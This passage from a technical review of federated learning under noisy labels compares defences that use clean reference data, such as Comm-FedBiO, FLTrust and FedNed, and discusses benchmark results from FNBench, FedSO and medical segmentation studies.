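Instead of setting a threshold, the server can search for the sample weights that produce the best model on clean data. Li, Pei and Huang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Robust Federated Learning with Noisy Labels*, give each sample i a weight λ_i between 0 and 1 and solve two nested problems:

- inner problem: find the model θ(λ) that minimises the weighted loss (1/n)·Σ_i λ_i·loss_i(θ) on the clients' data
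- outer problem: find the weights λ that minimise the loss of θ(λ) on the clean data

The method, Comm-FedBiO, alternates between training the model on the clients for a few steps with the current label weights and estimating on the server how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on clean data. Suppose the clients label 60 of 100 clear cat pictures "dog" and 40 "cat". Raising the weight of a "dog" label makes the model less likely to recognise cats, which raises the loss on clean cat pictures, so the method lowers that weight. It does this even though most of the labels are wrong, because the clean data determines whether a weight goes up or down.

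The exact calculation needs the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The network in the experiments has roughly 100,000 parameters, so this matrix has about ten billion entries. Comm-FedBiO uses compressed versions of the matrix, so clients send messages a twentieth of the size of the model. They also send one number per sample.

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments used ten clients with 500 images each and a server with 500 clean images. Either 40% of the labels were wrong at every client or each client had its own rate between 20 and 90%. Comm-FedBiO was much more accurate than FedAvg, and on MNIST it came close to a model trained only on the correctly labelled samples. It also beat FOCUS, which can only weight whole clients and so can do little when all of them are noisy. The filter of Tuor and colleagues did worse too, and Li, Pei and Huang found it sensitive to the benchmark model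 and the threshold. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the 500 clean images, which matters because the server held as much data as any client. The wrong labels were also random, so the mathematics suggests that the method would work on asymmetric noise, but these tests don't show it.

### Screening updates

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, designed their method for malicious clients. The server trains on its own clean data in every round, just as a client would, and compares the clients' updates with its own. Let g_0 be the server's update and g_k the update from client k. The client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if the cosine is negative:

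TS_k = max(0, cos(g_k, g_0))

The server rescales every update to the length of g_0 and averages them, weighted by trust score. A client whose update points away from the server's has no influence, and sending a longer update doesn't increase a client's influence. Dataset size no longer affects the weights, so a clinic with 1,000 scans gets the same weight as a hospital with 9,000 if their trust scores are equal.

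The clean set had only 100 examples in the main experiments. On moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, 20 of 100 clients changed every label from class c to class 9 − c. FLTrust reached 82% accuracy, FedAvg 79%, the median 55% and Krum 44%. Against attacks that altered the updates, FLTrust kept at least 80% accuracy, while FedAvg fell as low as 10%. Clients took one training step per round in these tests. With several local passes, updates from honest clients would diverge more, and their trust scores would probably fall.

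A hundred examples were enough to show roughly which direction an update should take, but too few to train a good model. On MNIST, a model trained only on them had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust when there was no attack.

### Public images without labels

The methods above all need labelled reference data. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning with Extremely Noisy Clients via Negative Distillation*, need only 128 unlabelled public images, which can show different things from the clients' images. Their method, FedNed, deals with clients that have more than about 90% wrong labels:

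1. The server runs each client's model on the public images several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and averages the predictions.
2. If the averaged predictions are spread over many classes, the server considers the client extremely noisy and leaves its model out of the average.
3. The server then adjusts the averaged model to make its predictions on the public images differ from those of the noisy models. This is "negative distillation", in which the noisy models serve as bad teachers.
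4. In the next round, each noisy client trains two models, one on its recorded labels and one on labels predicted by the shared model. The second model can join the average if it passes the uncertainty test.

In step 3, the server takes the reciprocals of a noisy model's outputs and converts them into probabilities. If the noisy model gives 0.7 to cat, 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to horse, the reciprocals are 1.4, 5 and 10, and the standard conversion (softmax) puts 99% on horse. Taken literally, the formula trains the shared model to choose the class to which the noisy model gives the lowest probability, which is an odd target when there are several wrong classes.

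Negative distillation adds a little accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 test where five of 20 clients had 99% wrong labels, FedAvg reached 74.3%. Excluding the noisy clients raised this to 80.0%, adding negative distillation gave 81.9%, and the full method gave 82.1%. The choice of public images hardly mattered in another test, where Lu and colleagues got 85.0% with photographs from CIFAR-100 and 84.9% with handwritten digits.

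The uncertainty test works for symmetric noise, which makes all of a model's predictions uncertain. A client that labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat" trains a model that makes wrong predictions with high confidence, and the server can't detect these errors using unlabelled images.

In RHFL, which Fang and Ye introduced in 2022, clients predict the classes of public images and learn from each other's predictions, so they don't need identical networks. A confidence score determines each client's influence, and local training uses symmetric cross-entropy. Morafah and colleagues tested RHFL with 5,000 public images on evenly split CIFAR-10, with 50% noise at half of the clients. It reached 23.5% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for FedAvg. A later version, RHFL+, did better in *Federated Learning and Class Imbalances* (2026), where ten clients had symmetric noise at random rates of up to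 50%. Its accuracy was over 2% higher than that of clients training alone, which is a weaker baseline than FedAvg.

Such predictions are less useful when classes are spread unevenly across clients. *Who to Trust?* (2025) finds that exchanging predictions on public images helps considerably when all clients hold all classes. When each client has seen only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, most public images are unfamiliar to it. Methods that gave more weight to clients familiar with an image helped most in this setting, but reached only about 40% accuracy.

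| Method | Reference data in the tests | Labels needed | Upload besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS | A fifth of the activity data | Yes | One loss |
| Tuor and colleagues' filter | 1–5% of the original data | Yes | One loss per sample |
| ClipFL | 5,000 images | Yes | Nothing |
| Comm-FedBiO | 500 images | Yes | Compressed derivatives, one number per sample |
| FLTrust | 100 examples | Yes | Nothing |
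| FedNed | 128 public images | No | A second model from noisy clients |
| RHFL | 5,000 public images | No | Predictions, which replace the model |

FOCUS, ClipFL, FLTrust and FedNed all examine clients' models or updates one at a time, so they don't work with ordinary secure aggregation. Tuor and colleagues' filter does, because it finishes before the clients upload any models.

### How many clean images, and why to check each class

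The number of clean images the server needs depends on what they are used to measure. If a model correctly classifies 80% of a class, its measured accuracy on n clean images of that class has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/n), which is 0.09 with 20 images and 0.03 with 200. With 20 images, sampling error alone could easily produce a measured accuracy anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.98.

When label errors are asymmetric, measuring accuracy on each class separately can give the server much stronger evidence than measuring overall accuracy on the same clean images. Suppose a client's labels are correct except in one of ten classes, and its model's accuracy on that class is 20% instead of 80%. Overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 74%. With 200 clean images, 20 per class, that drop is about two standard errors and could easily be chance. The drop within the affected class is almost seven standard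 errors.

None of the labelled methods above does this. FOCUS adds up losses over all classes, ClipFL ranks clients by overall accuracy, and FLTrust gives each client a single trust score. As a rough illustration for FLTrust, suppose the correct update is the sum of ten perpendicular parts of equal length, one per class. If a client exactly reverses one part, its update still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the correct one.

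Checking every class produces more false alarms. With 100 clients and ten classes, the server makes 1,000 comparisons. If it tests each class on 20 images, every model's true accuracy is 80%, and it flags any result more than two standard errors below that, it will flag about 32 results by chance. The server could act only if a model fails on the same class again with new images, or it could reduce the client's influence on that class instead of removing the client.

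If the server may share its images, each client's staff could also label them. Comparing their labels with the trusted ones would measure the client's transition matrix without using a model. Twenty images per class would be enough to detect that staff label 60% of cats as dogs, but too few to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one.

### When the clean set has the wrong classes

A clean set with few or no examples of a class can do more harm than having no clean set. If it contains no cats, the benchmark model of Tuor and colleagues gives every cat picture a high loss, and the clients discard all their cat pictures, including the correctly labelled ones. Nothing in Comm-FedBiO's objective favours keeping them either, since a model that never predicts "cat" does well on the clean data. In FLTrust, the server's own update makes the model less likely to predict "cat", so a client with mostly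 cat pictures may receive a trust score of zero.

Cao and colleagues measured this effect by drawing a growing share of their 100 clean examples from a single class. The table shows percent accuracy on moderately uneven data.

| Share from one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, flipped labels | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 82 | 82 | 95 | 95 |
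| 40% | 82 | 80 | 94 | 92 |
| 60% | 79 | 76 | 92 | 90 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 | 89 | 75 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 11 |

A moderate class imbalance in the server's clean dataset does little harm to the shared model. When one class makes up 80% of the dataset, the other nine have about two examples each, and the shared model does no better than guessing on CIFAR-10, even without an attack.

As with FedDS, clients with few classes get low scores even if their labels are perfect and the clean set is balanced. ClipFL could easily rank a client with all ten classes and many wrong labels above a correctly labeled client with only a few classes. This probably explains much of why the share of removed clients that were noisy fell from 98% to 72%. The server could test each model only on the classes that the client holds, but it would then need to know the client's class counts.

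### Whether such data can exist

Kang and colleagues object that a clean dataset on the server contradicts the privacy principles of federated learning, because the server should know nothing about the clients' data before training. Dong and colleagues argue that relying on outside clean data makes a system harder to deploy. The privacy objection seems too strong if the server collects its own images, since these reveal nothing about the clients, but it is more convincing if the images must come from the clients to be representative.

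Cao and colleagues reply that labelling about 100 examples is often affordable. They cite Google, which had employees type on its phone keyboard to create clean data for next-word prediction. Morafah and colleagues suggest using public health datasets, or paying annotators and having experts check their work. They also replaced ClipFL's validation photographs with 10,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and accuracy fell by at most 0.65 points. This result is encouraging for common objects, which such generators draw well, but it provides little evidence about rare diseases.

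Rare classes also take the most work to label. To find 20 epidural bleeds in the brain scans from the FedSO experiments, an expert would have to read about 840 random scans. A hundred random scans are enough for FLTrust to run, but they would contain only two or three epidural bleeds, too few to check how a hospital labels that diagnosis.

In most of the experiments, the clean data also probably resembles the clients' data more closely than it would in practice, because both usually come from the same dataset. A real server's scans might come from a different scanner, and its experts might distinguish two diagnoses differently than the hospitals do. A client could then look noisy because its images or labeling conventions differ from the server's.

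The clean data can be spread across the clients. In *Communication-Efficient Federated Bilevel Optimization with Local and Global Lower Level Problems* (2023), each client holds 50 clean images of a different class, and the clients jointly learn the sample weights. The method consistently outperformed the methods it was compared with, and the clean images mattered more as the noise increased. Hospitals could do something similar by having experts review a few dozen scans on site, without any scan having to leave the building.

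## How the defences compare in common tests

A new method usually performs best in the paper that introduces it. But in tests that run many methods on the same data with the same training schedule, plain FedAvg beats many specialised defences, and a defence that performs best in one test can do worse than FedAvg in another.

### Pair flip in FNBench

FNBench covers 18 methods. The table gives F1 scores for FedAvg and four of the defences under pair flip, at noise rates from 0 to 40%.

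| Method | CIFAR-10, sharding | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 1.0 | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | CIFAR-100, sharding | CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 1.0 | CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 54.3 | 76.8 | 63.8 | 34.5 | 45.6 | 43.4 |
| Co-teaching | 53.3 | 75.7 | 62.6 | 37.6 | 46.5 | 46.1 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 56.3 | 70.4 | 56.9 | 29.4 | 37.7 | 35.4 |
| FedNoRo | 58.1 | 77.7 | 72.4 | 40.1 | 42.3 | 42.0 |
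| FedELC | 65.9 | 77.8 | 72.8 | 37.6 | 41.9 | 42.3 |

FedELC scores highest of all 18 methods on every CIFAR-10 split, and FedNoRo comes second. On the Dirichlet splits of CIFAR-100, however, both score 1 to 4 points below FedAvg. Both methods use each client's average loss on each class to look for noisy clients. With 100 classes, each average covers only about five images, which may be why the methods help less.

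Co-teaching gains 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-100 and loses about 1 on CIFAR-10. Its scores are slightly too high because Jiang and colleagues report the better of its two networks. In a real project, identifying the better network would require correctly labelled data.

Jiang and Nannan Wu both worked on FNBench, which tests methods they had developed. Jiang led the work on FedELC, and Wu is the lead author of FedNoRo. They may have known better how to set up their own methods than the others. However, FedLSR is also Jiang's method, and it came close to the bottom on CIFAR-100.

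### Human labels and news texts

FedAvg is harder to beat when the label errors come from people. The next table gives FNBench's F1 scores on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. It includes FedProx, a general federated method that penalises clients' models for moving far from the shared one but does not address label noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, even | CIFAR-10N, sharding | CIFAR-10N, Dirichlet 0.5 | CIFAR-100N, even | CIFAR-100N, sharding | CIFAR-100N, Dirichlet 0.5 |
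|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 88.4 | 64.1 | 73.0 | 57.2 | 44.2 | 55.6 |
| FedProx | 87.7 | 68.8 | 79.2 | 54.5 | 44.5 | 54.4 |
| Co-teaching | 84.4 | 63.8 | 59.7 | 55.4 | 43.6 | 53.0 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 83.5 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 44.2 | 31.9 | 37.0 |
| FedNoRo | 87.1 | 77.1 | 81.4 | 55.6 | 52.7 | 49.5 |
| FedELC | 87.6 | 78.1 | 82.3 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 53.0 |

Eleven of the 18 methods specifically target noisy labels, and nine of those score below FedAvg on both datasets and on every split. The other two, FedNoRo and FedELC, gain up to 14 points on uneven data but lose about 1 point on even data, which suggests that much of their gain comes from compensating for each client's class prior. The FedProx results on CIFAR-10N support this, since FedProx gains 5 to 6 points on two of the uneven splits without doing anything about wrong labels.

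The ranking changes again on the AGNews texts. Under pair flip, symmetric cross-entropy scores 62.9 and Co-teaching 62.8, against 59.6 for FedAvg, 59.7 for FedNoRo and 57.5 for FedELC. Co-teaching's two networks differ by roughly 10 to 20% on this task, so reporting the better one affects its score more here. SELFIE, a centralised method that relabels samples using the network's earlier predictions, is among the best on CIFAR-100 but scores only 27.4 on AGNews, little better than guessing among four categories.

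### FedSO's comparison

Peng and colleagues compared FedSO with 15 other methods. All the synthetic noise comes from their noise spectrum, at a rate of 40%. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the brain scans, where it gives class-averaged recall.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 72.8 | 40.7 | 69.1 | 50.9 | 26.7 |
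| Symmetric cross-entropy | 81.8 | 54.6 | 79.5 | 54.0 | 29.5 |
| Co-teaching | 75.6 | 48.6 | 75.3 | 54.8 | 27.3 |
| FedCorr | 76.0 | 51.8 | 72.8 | 54.7 | 23.4 |
| FedELC | 76.5 | 39.5 | 70.2 | 48.8 | 29.3 |
| FedNoRo | 66.9 | 42.5 | 65.5 | 51.5 | 29.4 |
| FedEFC | 66.1 | 35.8 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 29.7 |
| FedRG | 83.7 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 58.6 | 43.1 |
| FedSO | 87.8 | 68.0 | 83.5 | 61.4 | 49.3 |

FedSO performs best on all five datasets. The test and its synthetic noise design come from the FedSO paper, but that design can't explain FedSO's lead of 3 to 4 points on the human labels. Symmetric cross-entropy does remarkably well for a one-line change to the loss. FedRG and FedSO also use it, so the three best methods on CIFAR-10 share a loss.

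Guessing would give a recall of 20% on the brain scans, and only FedRG and FedSO get far above that. Small gaps between the other methods probably mean little. For example, FedEFC scored 3 points higher than FedAvg on these scans, even though its first phase, which is plain FedAvg, lasted for at least 96 of the 100 rounds.

### Real errors in medical images

*Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) compares FedAvg with four other methods on segmentation, in which the model assigns a class to every point of an image. The six datasets contain real disagreements between annotators or mistakes by labelling software. Most errors are inaccurate outlines or missing structures. Only one dataset, of prostate tissue, has many labels that confuse one class with another, the kind of error closest to asymmetric noise.

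None of the four methods confused classes significantly less than FedAvg. FedCorr overlapped most with the reference labels on the prostate images, scoring 35.0 out of 100 when all clients trained on noisy labels, against 30.6 for FedAvg. But its lead was larger when all clients trained on the reference labels, at 39.1 against 32.1, so its advantage on these images probably comes from its unusual training order and not from correcting labels. On a set of eye photographs, FedCorr scored 11 points below FedAvg with clean labels. The pathologists also disagreed so often about the prostate images that the reference labels are doubtful.

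Over all six datasets, the best methods were FedSelect, which chooses samples and clients by how training progresses, and IOP-FL, which adapts the model to each client. FedAvg came third. The distribution of errors over the clients also mattered. On lung scans, FedAvg scored 56.7 when half of the scans at every client had noisy labels, but 52.6 when two of the four clients had only noisy labels, although those two clients held just 29% of all scans.

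### Why the rankings change

On CIFAR-10N with a Dirichlet 0.5 split, symmetric cross-entropy scores 13 points below FedAvg in FNBench but 10 points above it in the FedSO comparison. Both tests use a ResNet-18 with the same learning rate, batch size and loss weights.

FNBench and the FedSO comparison differ mainly in the amount of training, with an average client making 60 passes over its data in the first and 1,500 in the second. Symmetric cross-entropy learns slowly but memorises fewer wrong labels, so it does better with longer training. The number of clients is a less likely cause of the different results. When the noise was synthetic and every client took part in every round, symmetric cross-entropy reached 81.8% with 20 clients and 80.5% with 100.

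FedProx and FedNoRo show the opposite pattern. They beat FedAvg on this split by 6 and 8 points in FNBench, but trail it by 2 and 4 points in the FedSO comparison. Both methods try to limit the harm from uneven classes, which helps when only ten of 100 clients take part in each round, because the mix of classes then changes from round to round. When all clients take part and train for much longer, memorisation seems to become the bigger problem.

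The gap between methods also depends on which rounds are reported. On CIFAR-10 with synthetic noise, FedAvg averaged 80.3% accuracy over its best ten rounds and 72.8% over its last ten, while FedSO only fell from 88.0% to 87.8%. FedSO's lead is about 8 points over the best rounds and 15 over the last. FNBench's Clothing1M results and *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise* (2025) use each method's best accuracy during training, so they don't show any later decline.

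Even the batch size can reverse a ranking. In an FNBench experiment with symmetric noise, FedELC scored 5.5 points higher than FedAvg with batches of 128 images and 1.6 points lower with batches of 32. FedRN gained 23 points when the batch size dropped from 128 to 32, probably because its filter needs the extra training steps that smaller batches provide.

FedNoRo splits clients into clean and noisy groups. In its own tests on brain scans, 8 of 20 clients were clean even in the hardest setting, and it beat FedAvg by 13 points. In the FedSO comparison no client is clean, so the split isn't useful, and FedNoRo's lead on the same kind of scans shrinks to 3 points.

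Missing classes hurt FedNoRo more than FedAvg. In tests by Yu and colleagues, when a client had an 80% chance of holding any given class of CIFAR-10, FedNoRo reached 84.2% accuracy and FedAvg 82.6%. When the chance was only 20%, FedNoRo dropped to 37.5% and FedAvg to 61.3%. On the most uneven split of CIFAR-100, FedNoRo reached 14.6% and FedAvg 46.1%. The server has to fill in a loss for each class a client lacks, so when many are missing, its comparison of clients probably reflects their class mix more than their label noise.

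Liang and colleagues found FedNoRo among the most accurate methods on Clothing1M but worse than FedAvg on MNIST and CIFAR-10. None of these tests had a deliberately clean group of clients, so the lack of one can't by itself explain the difference.

FedEFC beat FedAvg by 8 points in the middle CIFAR-10 split of its own paper but lost to it by 7 in the FedSO comparison. Its late start on CIFAR-10 only partly explains the poor result. On CIFAR-100, it had at least 83 of its 250 rounds left for correction and still finished 5 points below FedAvg. By the time correction began, the model had probably memorised too many wrong labels for it to work.

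Initialisation also affects accuracy. FedSO starts from a network pretrained without labels, while most of its rivals in the main comparison do not. Peng and colleagues therefore reran five of them from FedSO's pretrained network. INCV (iterative noisy cross-validation) gained the most. It is a centralised method that, like FedSO, judges each label with a model trained on other data. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 72.9% to 86.2%, which cut FedSO's lead over the best rival from 4.1 points to 1.6. On CIFAR-100, FedSO's lead stayed at 3.5 points over FedRG, which already has its own pretraining. Starting from FedSO's network lowered FedELC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.5% to 74.7%.

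Some methods also depend heavily on the network architecture. In FNBench, FedRN's score dropped from 67.5 with a ResNet-18 to 42.1 with the larger ResNet-50, while FedELC's barely changed. Liang and colleagues reported that mean absolute error gave reasonable results on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer network but failed to converge with VGG-16.

The ranking of the defences can also depend on where the wrong labels come from. FedRG beats symmetric cross-entropy by 2 points on CIFAR-10 with synthetic noise but loses by 1 point on CIFAR-10N, where the label errors are human. The human errors may not be the only reason, because training was longer on CIFAR-10N and FedRG reached 81.8% before declining to 78.1%.

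### Computation, communication and disclosure

FNBench counts how often each method runs a client's data forwards through a network to get predictions, and backwards to compute the updates. The table applies those counts to five local passes over the data per round. The last column is based on the common rule of thumb that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Computation relative to FedAvg |
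|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, symmetric cross-entropy | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| FedNoRo, FedELC | 6 | 5 | 1.07 |
| FedRN, one neighbour | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| RFL | 10 | 5 | 1.33 |
| Co-teaching | 10 | 10 | 2.00 |

All the methods below the first row also need extra communication. Co-teaching sends a second network of millions of numbers, while FedNoRo and FedELC send only one number per class.

Liang and colleagues ranked methods by both accuracy and computing time in five tests. In each test, a method got 1 point for placing in the top tier, 2 for the second tier and 4 otherwise, so totals can range from 5 (best) to 20 (worst).

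| Method | Accuracy points | Computation points |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 7 | 5 |
| Co-teaching | 8 | 12 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 9 | 5 |
| FedNoRo | 17 | 5 |
| FedAvg | 18 | 5 |

They recommend symmetric and generalised cross-entropy as the standard baselines, but four of the five tests used symmetric noise and the fifth used Clothing1M. In FNBench's pair-flip tests, symmetric cross-entropy scored below FedAvg on five of the six image splits. It is easy enough to try in any project, but their recommendation is weak evidence that it will help against asymmetric noise.

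FedSO needs far more communication and computation. On CIFAR-10, the pretraining and the two teachers raise the total from 200 communication rounds to 420. A ResNet-18 is about 45 megabytes at four bytes per number, so each client uploads roughly 19 gigabytes instead of 9. Computation increases by less, about 77%, because each teacher trains on less than half of the data. Training each teacher for 20 rounds lowers the total to 340 rounds. FedAvg wouldn't benefit from the same extra rounds, since its accuracy peaked early and then declined.

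With robust losses, clients share only the usual model, whereas FedNoRo and FedELC also reveal each client's class-wise losses. In FedSO, clients send more kinds of statistics than in either of those methods, but the server needs only their sums or weighted averages over all clients.

### Few shared tests of methods that use clean data

The large comparisons mostly leave out defences that need a clean reference set. Jiang and colleagues excluded RHFL and FedNed because these rely on data held by the server, and Bujotzek and colleagues considered only methods that work without centrally held expert labels. The FedSO comparison includes FedNed. At a noise rate of 40%, however, FedNed never flagged a client as extremely noisy, so it behaved like FedAvg and reached the same 72.8% on CIFAR-10.

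In one smaller comparison, Comm-FedBiO beat FOCUS and the benchmark-model filter, but the test used only random label errors. Another, from FedCova, used asymmetric noise. FedCova did best in the harshest setting, followed by a method with a clean public dataset.

A fair test would let the other methods use the clean images too. The server could use even a small clean set to decide when to stop training. In the FedSO comparison, stopping at the right time would have raised FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.8% to about 80%, above the final accuracy of FedCorr, FedELC and Co-teaching. A method that uses clean data should therefore have to beat FedAvg stopped at the right time, not just FedAvg after hundreds of rounds of memorisation.

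### Assumptions, costs and typical failures

| Family | What it assumes | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust losses | The correct label is the most common one, and wrong labels look implausible | Almost none | Learns slowly and gives little protection when the confused classes look alike |
| Pretraining without labels | The images alone reveal useful differences between classes | About 100 more rounds in the CIFAR tests | The final layer still learns the annotators' bias |
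| Filtering and relabelling | Wrong labels have higher losses for part of the training | Up to twice the computation and upload | Discards correct labels of rare classes and keeps systematic mistakes |
| Models of each client's errors | Errors depend mainly on the true class, and some model can estimate that class | From a few counts on the client to twice the communication | Underestimates errors that the model has memorised or that all clients share |
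| Client weighting | Some clients have clean labels | Small statistics, and often access to individual models | Finds no meaningful clean group, or mistakes unusual classes for noise |
| Outlier-resistant averaging | Honest clients send similar updates | Little computation, but access to individual models | Removes the clients that hold rare classes |
| Clean reference data | The clean set covers every class and resembles the clients' data | Expert labelling, and often access to individual models | Rejects correct examples of classes that the clean set lacks |
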